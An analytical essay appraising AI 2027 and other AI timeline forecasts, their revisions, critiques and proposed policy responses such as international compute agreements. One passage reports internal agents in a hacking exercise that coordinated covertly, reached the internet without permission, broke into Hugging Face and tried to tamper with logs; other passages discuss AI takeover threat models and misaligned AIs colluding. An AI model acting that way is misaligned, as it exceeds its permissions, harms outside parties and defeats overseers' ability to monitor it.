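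In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares AI time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on the length of the tasks AI completes in their own work. At an 80% success rate, horizons estimated on METR's scale were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027 were 111 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 114 times as long as Google's.

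AI 2027 already allowed for a large gap between METR's tasks and real work. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle real projects of about six months, and he translated this into ten years on METR's scale, a factor of 20. If the true factor is 33 and stays constant, the coder needs less than one extra doubling of the horizon, a delay of a few months.

The comparison with AI 2027 also depends on which curve is used. At the end of 2026, a typical path from the original model has a horizon of about three working weeks, while the newer model's version of the same scenario has a horizon of about a year, roughly 17 times as long.

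Naam's other finding, which is harder to answer, is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. If the gap keeps widening, dates extrapolated from METR's trend will be increasingly too early. But the record covers only four months at one company, and people may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down its success rate.

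Most other forecasters underestimated AI progress, whereas AI 2027 overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was, as did Todd. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. AI 2027 did well by comparison, since events moved at 65% to 90% of the speed it predicted.

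*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* rates Aschenbrenner's forecasts in *Situational Awareness* as on track for the growth of AI's abilities, the pace of scaling and how much companies would invest. His date for AGI and his prediction that the American government would take over the effort are still open. The clear miss is his claim that freely downloadable models would fall far behind. By mid-2026 the best Chinese ones trailed the frontier by only three to six months.

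That miss matters because much of Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead depends on secrets that rivals can't get. He could reply that the Chinese companies kept up partly by training on the outputs of American models, and so rely on the companies they are chasing, but a lead would still be hard to keep.

Both scenarios have done better on technology than on politics, as did Kokotajlo's earlier story, *What 2026 looks like*. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) found that most of the story's technical claims held up, including those about models writing notes to themselves and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but most of its claims about politics and culture did not. Nardo argues that politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens with AI, so the forecasters' good record may not carry over. This applies especially to the later part of AI 2027,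 where nearly every turn of the plot depends on what governments and companies decide.

### What early hits can show

Lifland and Kokotajlo propose using the score to forecast. If events have been following the story at 75% speed, one should expect the rest to unfold at about that pace. In August Kokotajlo moved his AC forecast one month earlier for this reason.

The method's weakness is that most of the graded predictions concern compute, revenue and benchmarks, which were growing fast before AI contributed much to research. The rest of the story depends on AI speeding up research a great deal. Even if revenue matched AI 2027 exactly until the end of 2026, that would not show whether AI will be able to choose good experiments. A reader in a discussion on *SorenJ's Shortform* remarked that events were still in the part of AI 2027 that was easy to predict.

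A correct prediction is strong evidence for a forecast only if people with other views expected something different. Suppose AI 2027 gave a result an 80% chance, and a sceptic who expects superintelligence in 2045 gave it 60%. If the result happens, the odds favouring AI 2027's view over the sceptic's should rise by only a third.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows why the two might agree. Survey respondents who expected human-level AI before 2030 did predict somewhat higher benchmark scores. But someone who has long timelines because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real ability might predict the same scores as Lifland. Respondents also overestimated the top score on SWE-bench Verified, which was AI 2027's largest numerical miss. They expected 88% by the end of 2025, and the best model got 81%.

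Some of AI 2027's most important claims remain unscored. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that, until something goes wrong, nobody can grade a claim about whether a model has the goals its makers intended. The best available test of the later part of the scenario is how much AI speeds up AI research, because short and long timelines imply very different speedups. The authors had found this speedup the hardest quantity to measure.

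### Later, then earlier again

The next table gives the forecasters' own medians, after they adjusted their models' results. The April 2026 dates for TED-AI are the previous medians minus 1.5 years, the amount by which the forecasters said those medians had moved.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | – | 2030 |
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
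| July and August 2025 | TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

Both had moved their forecasts much further in earlier years. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070 in 2018, 2030 by the end of 2020, and 2027 after he joined OpenAI in 2022. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021, partly because he suspected that people who go into AI safety tend to expect AI early. He moved it to 2050 the next year after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks.

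Most of the December 2025 revision came from changes to the model, though newspapers treated it as a response to slow progress. According to the AI Futures Project, full automation of coding came three to five years later in the new model than in the old one. With Lifland's median settings and accelerating time horizons, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Reason | Effect on the date |
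|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it has automated coding | About 2 years later |
| New estimates, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | About 1 year later |

Only 0.6 of those five years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted. The largest share came from fixing mistakes, including the interpolation bug and the failure to allow for ideas getting harder to find. Lifland's median moved less than the model's because he had distrusted the old model and put the superhuman coder at 2030 when the corrected version gave December 2028.

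The return to earlier dates in April 2026 owed more to new evidence. METR had improved its test, and new models were continuing the fast trend that began in 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one, a judgement based on his impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6, rather than on a measurement. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone makes the date about six months earlier, which is a third of his total revision.

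The August medians moved only a little, but by then the forecasters had begun to use coding uplift and revenue as well as time horizons. The ranges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* show that they were still uncertain. Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time, and it fell between the other two.

| AC forecast, August 2026 | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
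| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

### The November surprise

Less than three months later, all of them thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. This was a large change for Lifland, who in August had given the AC, an easier milestone, only a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030.

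The main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions to this speedup multiply, AI's contribution is a factor of 2 to the power of 0.8, or 1.74, which agrees with the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. The table shows how this factor changes across METR's range, and what it would be if AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration.

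| Overall speed-up | From AI, if its share is 80% | From AI, if its share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speedup of progress by AI puts reality five months ahead of AI 2027. The scenario doesn't reach that speedup until about April 2027, just after its superhuman coder arrives.

The size of the lead depends on how one converts between the story's multiplier, which covers only software, and the 1.7, which covers all progress. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and software efficiency used to double every 4.5 months, an overall speed-up of 1.7 means that software is improving about 2.3 times as fast as before. The story's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026 and 3 in January, so it passes 2.3 around the new year. That makes the lead about two months. Accounting for the fact that ideas have become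 harder to find would raise the real-world multiplier and lengthen the lead.

Either way, the result reverses the August grading, in which AI's contribution to research was much further behind the story than the other measures were. AI probably improved a lot in the meantime, but not enough to explain the whole change, so at least one of the two estimates must have been far off. The August estimate is more likely to be the wrong one, because it relied on the forecasters' judgement about scattered evidence, while METR had worked inside a company for eleven weeks.

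The model did badly too, since even in Kokotajlo's version the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November was less than 4%. A result that unlikely could be chance, but it is also a reason to doubt the model. The biggest change in December 2025 had been to lower the estimate of how much AI helps with research before it can do all the coding, and that estimate then turned out too low. The corrections fixed real mistakes, but those mistakes may have been offsetting others in the opposite direction.

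The forecasters used only the runs that match METR's estimate to get their February 2027 median for the SAR, and this treats the 1.7 as more exact than it is. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of 1.3, so runs in which AI contributes only 1.2 should get some weight, and they would give later dates. The forecasters also tried simpler methods that rely less on the model.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
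|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra speed-up gained from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

These dates support the forecast better than the February one does. Most of them leave out any further acceleration from automation, so they could be too late. But they all depend heavily on evidence from one company, Anthropic, and staff have overestimated how much AI speeds up their work before. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusual, most of the dates would be wrong.

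If a SAR arrives in 2027, the original forecast's most likely year will have been correct. That wouldn't show that the model behind the forecast was sound, because it contained errors that moved its dates more than two years earlier.

### Replies to the new forecast

The update changed some minds, but others who also take short timelines seriously resisted it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat under 50%, though without a deliberate slowdown he would be surprised if nothing close to one had arrived by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, and that many of them should have changed their minds months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration.

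METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause of Anthropic's acceleration, but Karthik Tadepalli argues that extra compute for experiments is a likely one. A lab whose researchers can run many more experiments will progress faster even if AI is no more helpful than before, so AI would account for less of the acceleration. If it accounted for 50%, the speed-up from AI would fall from 1.7 to 1.4. Anthropic could largely settle this by publishing how much compute its researchers have had for experiments since 2024.

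In 2021, Paul Christiano argued, against Yudkowsky, that AI would transform the economy gradually before anything extreme happened. Mowshowitz reports that by November 2026 Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon and thought AIs might take over within six to 12 months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

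## Objections to the scenarios as a whole

Someone could accept that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic and still reject the scenarios. Some critics doubt that fast progress inside a lab would quickly change anything outside it. Others think AI still lacks abilities the scenarios require, or that a detailed story is a bad way to make a forecast.

### From the lab to the world

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the best-known alternative, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), with the Knight First Amendment Institute two weeks after AI 2027 came out. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, as did electricity and the internet, which they also count as normal technologies. They argue that each stage of this change has its own speed limit. Someone has to invent a method, such as the language model, then build products with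 it. People then have to learn to use the products, and organisations and laws have to adapt.

"Against Predictive Optimization" lists about 50 uses of software that predicts how people will behave or what will happen to them, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. "AI as Normal Technology" attributes much of the delay in adopting newer methods to safety concerns, and gives the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

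In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and his co-authors replied that hospitals and courts are the most cautious adopters, while the boldest adopters determine the pace of adoption. They cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having decided on it. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust such figures. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they cited a survey in which most doctors used AI, but the survey counted transcribing notes as use. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

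Slow adoption of AI across the economy wouldn't rule out the scenario in AI 2027, which mainly requires early adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies don't have to persuade a body like a hospital board before they adopt AI, and their staff already use the newest models. Slow adoption elsewhere could therefore delay many of the consequences of a takeoff without delaying the takeoff itself.

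Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds no matter how fast AI research moves, because benefits and harms come from using AI, not from developing it. They also deny that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, arguing that a better design can't remove obstacles outside the system. But they concede in a footnote that "our whole thesis might be wrong", and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

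That concession matters more now than when they made it. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to self-improvement. By July 2026, Narayanan had told an AI conference to take the possibility seriously and defended the framework "unless and until" some such discontinuity arrives (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026).

Narayanan still doubts that a sudden break is close. After Anthropic published its chart of how much research Claude leads, he argued that even automating every task wouldn't cause one. In his view, people can hand over anything they understand well enough to specify, but essential work remains between the tasks, and nobody can specify that work. He notes that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster.

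This objection disputes that research will be fast, so the reply about early adoption inside labs doesn't answer it. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled doesn't refute it either, because under Amdahl's law a doubling is possible even if slow human work took up to half of the original time. A tenfold speed-up would be much harder to reconcile with the objection, because such work could have taken at most a tenth of that time.

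### Whether defences would improve too

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepted the superintelligence in AI 2027 for the sake of argument but criticised the ending, in which it kills almost everyone. He objected that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though cures for cancer and ageing exist by 2029 in the same story. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's essay and replied to it in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*.

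For the bioweapon attack, Buterin estimates that cleaner indoor air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, tests with immediate results could cut it threefold, and strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce spread 18-fold. A person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so even measles would die out or barely keep spreading. Buterin argues that if the best AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-best can install air filters by then. He also expects developers to use AI to find bugs before they release software, and people to have personal AIs that help them resist manipulation.

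Kokotajlo's main reply is that no trustworthy AI would be available to build these defences. In the story, the leading company's rivals race just as hard, so their AIs are misaligned too. The leading AI can fund many impressive defence projects and neglect the few that would stop it. Kokotajlo accepts that a real attack would probably be messier than the one in the story. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI, but he expects that aligning an AI would set a company back by more than three months.

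Tom Davidson partly agreed with Buterin in the discussion. He thought a defender six months behind might be fine, because an AI trying to take over would also need years to build physical infrastructure. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, warned that several misaligned AIs could cooperate and share the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them might do better by exposing the others in exchange for a deal with humans.

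At the end of 2025 the top American companies were at most two months apart, which is closer to the world Buterin describes than to the one in the story. But the same gap matters more as research accelerates. If progress were ten times as fast, a company two months behind would be missing 20 months of progress at the old pace. Air filters would also take time to install, even if a very capable AI designed them. Buterin's argument makes a clean victory for the AI less likely if someone has a trustworthy AI near the frontier. It doesn't change estimates of when AI will take over research or how quickly superintelligence would follow, though Buterin separately expects AI to arrive later than it does in the story.

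### Automating research or automating everything

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for Epoch AI that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, and much less from automating research. Research is only one source of economic growth, alongside others such as investment in more equipment. They also doubted that AI would take over research early. A researcher's job requires many different skills, so an AI that could do all of it would already have taken over much other work. Erdil separately argued that full automation was probably decades away, partly because AI lacked many of these skills and partly because he expected a shortage of compute for experiments.

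The point about economic value doesn't count against a fast takeoff, because a lab can use AI researchers to build better AI even if those researchers add almost nothing to national income that year. A simulation by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached explosive growth with little automation outside software, but it assumed automated software research, the step Erdil thinks will take a long time.

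His point about skills is a better argument for a late arrival, but it also makes a fast takeoff more plausible. If AI research requires almost every human skill, AI will be slow to master it, but could then take over most other jobs soon afterwards. If it requires only a few skills, AI could master it early and still be poor at running a business. A sceptic therefore can't rely fully on the range of skills research requires to argue for a late arrival while also arguing that AI will be slow to spread to other work because it lacks the skills for it.

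The evidence from Anthropic suggests that AI can greatly speed up AI research while people still do most of the work in the wider economy. This counts against the prediction that broad automation would come first, but it doesn't show that AI can do the last and hardest parts of a researcher's job.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect a late arrival for a related reason. They think nobody can build "strong AGI" inside a lab, because it would have to learn from repeated use in the real world, which takes time. The term comes from *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement they published in Asterisk with three of the AI 2027 authors in November 2025, where it means AI that learns, adapts and works independently at least as well as top humans. Both sides agree that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within ten years.

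AI 2027 answers that this depends on how much experience an AI needs. Self-driving cars took two decades of testing, but a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It says there is no reason to think AI can't learn as efficiently as a person, or more so. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims a permanent limit, but it doesn't show that AI will learn this efficiently by 2027 or 2028, and the scenario's dates for superintelligence require it fairly soon.

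### Learning on the job

Some critics point to abilities that present methods don't provide, such as continual learning, which means keeping what one learns from each day's work. The New Atlantis describes how Google gave its Gemini 1.5 Pro model a grammar and a short dictionary of Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model translated from English into Kalamang as well as people who had the same materials. But this didn't change the model's weights, so it would need the materials again next time.

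A lab can partly get around this by having its AI researchers keep notes and by training the next model on what they found. That works for facts, such as which experiments failed, but it may work less well for the intuition about a problem that a researcher develops over months and can't easily write down. In AI 2027, OpenBrain updates its models continuously, so the objection to that scenario is that this ability arrives too early.

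Another objection concerns judgement when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer was right. Steve Newman, in Second Thoughts, points out that AI beat the average radiologist at various image tasks long ago but still can't do a radiologist's job. Lifland told him that large coding projects also require this kind of judgement, such as deciding how to approach the work or noticing when it is on the wrong track. Lifland expects AI to learn it from those projects and then apply it elsewhere.

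### What the proofs show

In the joint statement, all the authors expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Results in mathematics proved them wrong in less than a year. In October 2026, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve. Many other results had assumed the conjecture was true. Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's computer-checked refutation in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), Anthropic released an internal model's proof that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old open question about infinite-dimensional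 spaces.

Present methods can clearly do more than repeat what people already know. To find proofs like these, an AI needs new ideas and must choose well among many possible approaches, which is part of research taste. But people had already decided that the problems were important, a computer could check the answers, and an AI could abandon a thousand failed proofs without losing much.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test without those advantages. The researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' authors grade the results. According to R&D World, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional credits for chips. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions,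 and the graders clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra also failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and graders who have spent months on one approach may undervalue another. The test also used different models from those that produced the autumn's proofs, so some of the difference in results may come from newer models being better. Narayanan, whose team ran the test, thinks AI might overcome these weaknesses soon. Still, the result agrees with what METR reported that autumn about the limits of AI working on its own.

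AI research falls between proving theorems and answering open-ended questions. When a lab wants to train a model more cheaply, each experiment measures whether an idea worked, so AI can learn from the results. But a failed experiment costs far more than a failed proof. The proofs make it more likely that AI will soon be good at choosing experiments when the goal is clear, but they aren't evidence that it has good research taste in general. AI may take longer to become good at deciding which goals to pursue. Repeating the NeurIPS test on a few dozen papers, with the models that found the proofs, would show how far their skill carries over to AI research.

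### Vivid details and small probabilities

Each added detail makes a story easier to picture and can make it feel more likely, but it can lower and never raise the probability that the whole story is true. Psychologists call the mistake of judging a more detailed version of a story more likely the conjunction fallacy. The table uses made-up probabilities for some events like those in AI 2027.

| Event added to the story | Chance if everything above it happens | Chance of the whole story so far |
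|---|---|---|
| AI takes over AI research in 2027 | 40% | 40% |
| Superintelligence follows within a year | 50% | 20% |
| China steals a leading model along the way | 40% | 8% |
| A whistleblower leaks evidence that the AI is misaligned | 30% | 2.4% |
| A committee votes to carry on anyway | 50% | 1.2% |

Readers who find the full story convincing may far overestimate its 1.2% chance. But it is also a mistake to dismiss AI 2027 because of that figure, since its central claim is in the first two rows, which together have a 20% chance. Superintelligence could still arrive that fast if China stole nothing.

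A story made only of likely events would also mislead. Lifland gave Filan the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. In any given month, probably nothing extraordinary will happen, so a cautious writer would leave such events out. But the chance of at least one over five years is 84%. Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few surprises, although adding more would have given critics more unlikely details to attack.

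Newman worries that most surprises cause delays, as they do in other large projects. The forecasting model behind AI 2027 allowed for unexpected delays, but he wasn't sure it allowed for enough. So far there have been surprises in both directions. Coding benchmark scores in 2025 were lower than the scenario projected, while METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic was much higher than the forecasters' newer model had predicted.

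Exact dates also make guesses look like measurements, which was part of titotal's complaint about the timelines model. Lifland told Filan that moving the story's events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team made few such changes after completing the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Those forecasts mostly explain the authors' reasoning, and they did not generate the months in the story. Readers could easily think they did, because the website shows the story beside a panel of changing numbers.

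### The case for writing it down

Lifland defends the scenario format by arguing that people had often said AI might take over without working out how. A specific story gives others something to disagree with, and reaches many more readers than an abstract argument. Writing one can also expose problems in the writers' own thinking. For example, the team tried to write a good ending in which people needed more than two or three months to make AI safe, but couldn't find a version of world politics that seemed realistic and allowed that much time.

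Kokotajlo asked Buterin to do the same exercise in a few pages, starting with defences people could begin building in 2025 and continuing to 2035. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble deciding who builds the defences and when.

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to write such scenarios. When the AI 2027 team asked them what 2027 would look like, they said it would be much like 2025, and they think forecasting later years this way makes sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They are right that institutions and political choices could lead to very different futures. But a view that makes few predictions with dates is hard to score, and critics know exactly where AI 2027 has been wrong because it made so many detailed predictions.

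Writers can also be specific without choosing a single story. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 uncertainties to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. The team discarded the combinations of answers it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, out of 512 possible, and grouped the rest into about ten scenarios, which it doesn't present as predictions. Offering several scenarios makes it harder for readers to fix on one date, but it doesn't tell them which scenario to expect. The choice of scenarios can still skew their expectations. For example, the team left out a future with powerful, freely available models and no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policymakers.

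### A warning that could encourage a race

AI 2027 says in a footnote that its writers hope the story doesn't come true and aren't trying to make it do so. Readers can still take it as a warning about China rather than about speed, since in the story China steals OpenBrain's model and stays only months behind. The story has reached people with the power to act on it, including JD Vance, the American vice president, who said in a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it.

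Buterin worries about the assumption that the only safe plan is for one well-meaning project to win. If that project's AI turned out to be misaligned, nobody else would be strong enough to resist it. Kokotajlo agrees and wants countries to regulate advanced AI together.

Almost everyone dies in the race ending, so it gives readers little reason to favor racing. The slowdown ending is easier to misread because the American company pauses briefly, keeps its lead and gets a good outcome. Lifland told Filan that the people in that ending get lucky and can't be confident their AI is safe. He and his co-authors included it partly to show that they weren't certain of disaster, not because they thought a pause of a few months was a reliable plan. AI companies were already competing hard before April 2025, so it is difficult to tell whether the story has made anyone move faster.

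## What the combination implies for preparation

Short timelines and fast takeoff together leave little time to prepare, either before AI takes over AI research or during the takeoff that follows. People would have to rely on the laws, institutions and safety methods they already have, plus whatever they can finish in the next year or two. Either condition alone would leave more time. Governments would have years to get ready if AI didn't take over AI research until the 2040s, even if superintelligence followed within months. A decade-long takeoff, even one that started next year, would let them learn from each new model as it appeared.

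### Nine months to pass a law

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. In AI 2027, the superhuman coder arrives in March and superintelligence arrives nine months later, in December. A similar bill introduced the day the coder arrived would be signed at about the time superintelligence arrived and take effect three months later. If takeoff instead lasted 13 months, the takeoff forecast's median, the law would be in force for about a month before superintelligence arrived.

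The legislator would also have to know that the coder had arrived. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. Chan and colleagues say some existing reporting rules, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to measure. A company's warning can also come late. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold for accelerated research by mid-July 2026, about four months before the company said it had.

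Safety researchers would have less time too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 internal agents hacking exercises to complete in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with records of their actions. Outside investigators published a report in August. At the pace of 2026, people can study such an incident before the next generation of models arrives, but in a fast takeoff the models involved might train their successors before anyone has finished studying it.

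Kokotajlo's main fear is a chain in which each AI is responsible for making the next one trustworthy. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, he pointed out that the chain would start with AIs that aren't reliably aligned today.

A fast takeoff also makes small leads more valuable. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to strike first. The size of the lead limits how long the leader can pause to deal with a problem. Kokotajlo put the American lead over China at about six months, so a pause that preserved some of it could last only a few months.

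### Secrecy or shared control

Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to protect and extend its lead. In *Situational Awareness*, he called on the labs to guard their algorithms and models against foreign spies, and expected the government to run the final stage of development by 2027 or 2028, as it ran the Manhattan Project. With a comfortable lead, the project could use some of that time for safety work. But the best Chinese models were only three to six months behind by mid-2026, so the lead this plan requires may not exist. A crash programme would also give China a strong reason to race or to sabotage it.

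AI 2027's slowdown ending has a similar weakness, since the leading company's brief pause succeeds partly through luck. The authors wrote that they didn't endorse many of the choices made in that ending. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, so even the ending in which people survive leaves a few of them in charge.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published their recommendations in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it by ten years. The scenario compares five options, which Kokotajlo explained to Lawfare.

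| Option | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| Plan D | Races ahead as fast as possible |
| Plan C | Slows down by a few months, but stays ahead of China |
| Plan B | Does the same and also holds China back, with export controls, sabotage or even military strikes |
| Plan A | Agrees with China to develop AI slowly, with each side able to check on the other |
| Plan S | Agrees with China to shut development down |

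Aschenbrenner's project falls between Plans B and C, and the slowdown ending is close to Plan C. By August, Kokotajlo gave Plan A an 18% chance of being adopted and Plan D a 20% chance.

Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how Plan A would work. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can make. They would trace existing chips through sales records and move them to data centres that the other side's inspectors can enter. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips.

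Some of these data centres would only serve customers, whose conversations would stay private. Slow connections between the chips would make training a new model there very inefficient. Research and training would take place in other data centres and be public. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo saying companies should share "everything but the model weights". This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's approach to algorithms, although both plans keep the finished models secure.

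Companies would keep building better models up to a limit that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the best human experts and put those AIs to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Life would still change very quickly. Kokotajlo expects governments would have to cap economic growth, perhaps at one doubling a year.

### If the agreement breaks down

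Tom Davidson calls the chips that would accumulate under such an agreement "dry tinder". If the agreement collapsed, both countries could use them to race. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast, so a hundred times the compute would make it about ten times as fast. A takeoff that would have taken a year before the agreement would then take about five weeks.

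Plan A therefore equips the new data centres with kill switches that either country can use. As a cruder safeguard, the United States could build its centres in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the other side could easily seize them. Either method would get rid of the extra chips, but everyone would still have the published research, so if the agreement collapsed, the race that followed could still be faster than the one the agreement was meant to prevent.

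Waiting too long is also risky. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips could eventually start its own intelligence explosion, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the main treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades. He concludes that the two countries should aim to finish within a decade or two.

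A more immediate problem is that the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare. That was manageable when the plan was based on superintelligence arriving in 2030. In November the forecasters decided that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, which could be before the equipment is ready. Lifland and colleagues therefore called for an industry-wide pause or a substantial slowdown, ideally a pause followed by an international agreement. They argued that companies aren't on track to align such an AI, and that China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself. If they are right about theft, an American company that hurries to build such an AI may also help China get one.

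Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in *AI 2040* before the deal with China. He thinks domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. They could also start sooner, which matters more now that his forecast has moved earlier.

### Three priorities without a date

Chan and colleagues recommend preparing in three ways that don't depend on a particular year or a treaty.

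The first preparation is to make AI companies' research more visible. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast their models are improving and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Independent evaluators could test models before companies use them internally.

The second is the ability to steer or slow an intelligence explosion. Governments could limit how much AI capabilities increase in a given period, require some automated research to run on isolated networks, and prepare ways to check that other countries are keeping an agreement.

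The third is adaptation, which includes emergency plans, defences against biological attacks and safeguards against governments misusing AI. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves. People have to manufacture and deliver vaccines, so they need to build the capacity to do that in advance.

These proposals are easier to adopt than Plan A, and they would still make sense if the forecasts were wrong by ten years. They are also much less specific. The group mostly lists measures for policymakers to consider, and doesn't say how fast is too fast or who should decide.

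### What the companies proposed

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or include a penalty for violations.

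The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens, and a better model has a lower score. OpenAI's chief scientist had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which included the company's own scores even though they would help competitors see where it stood.

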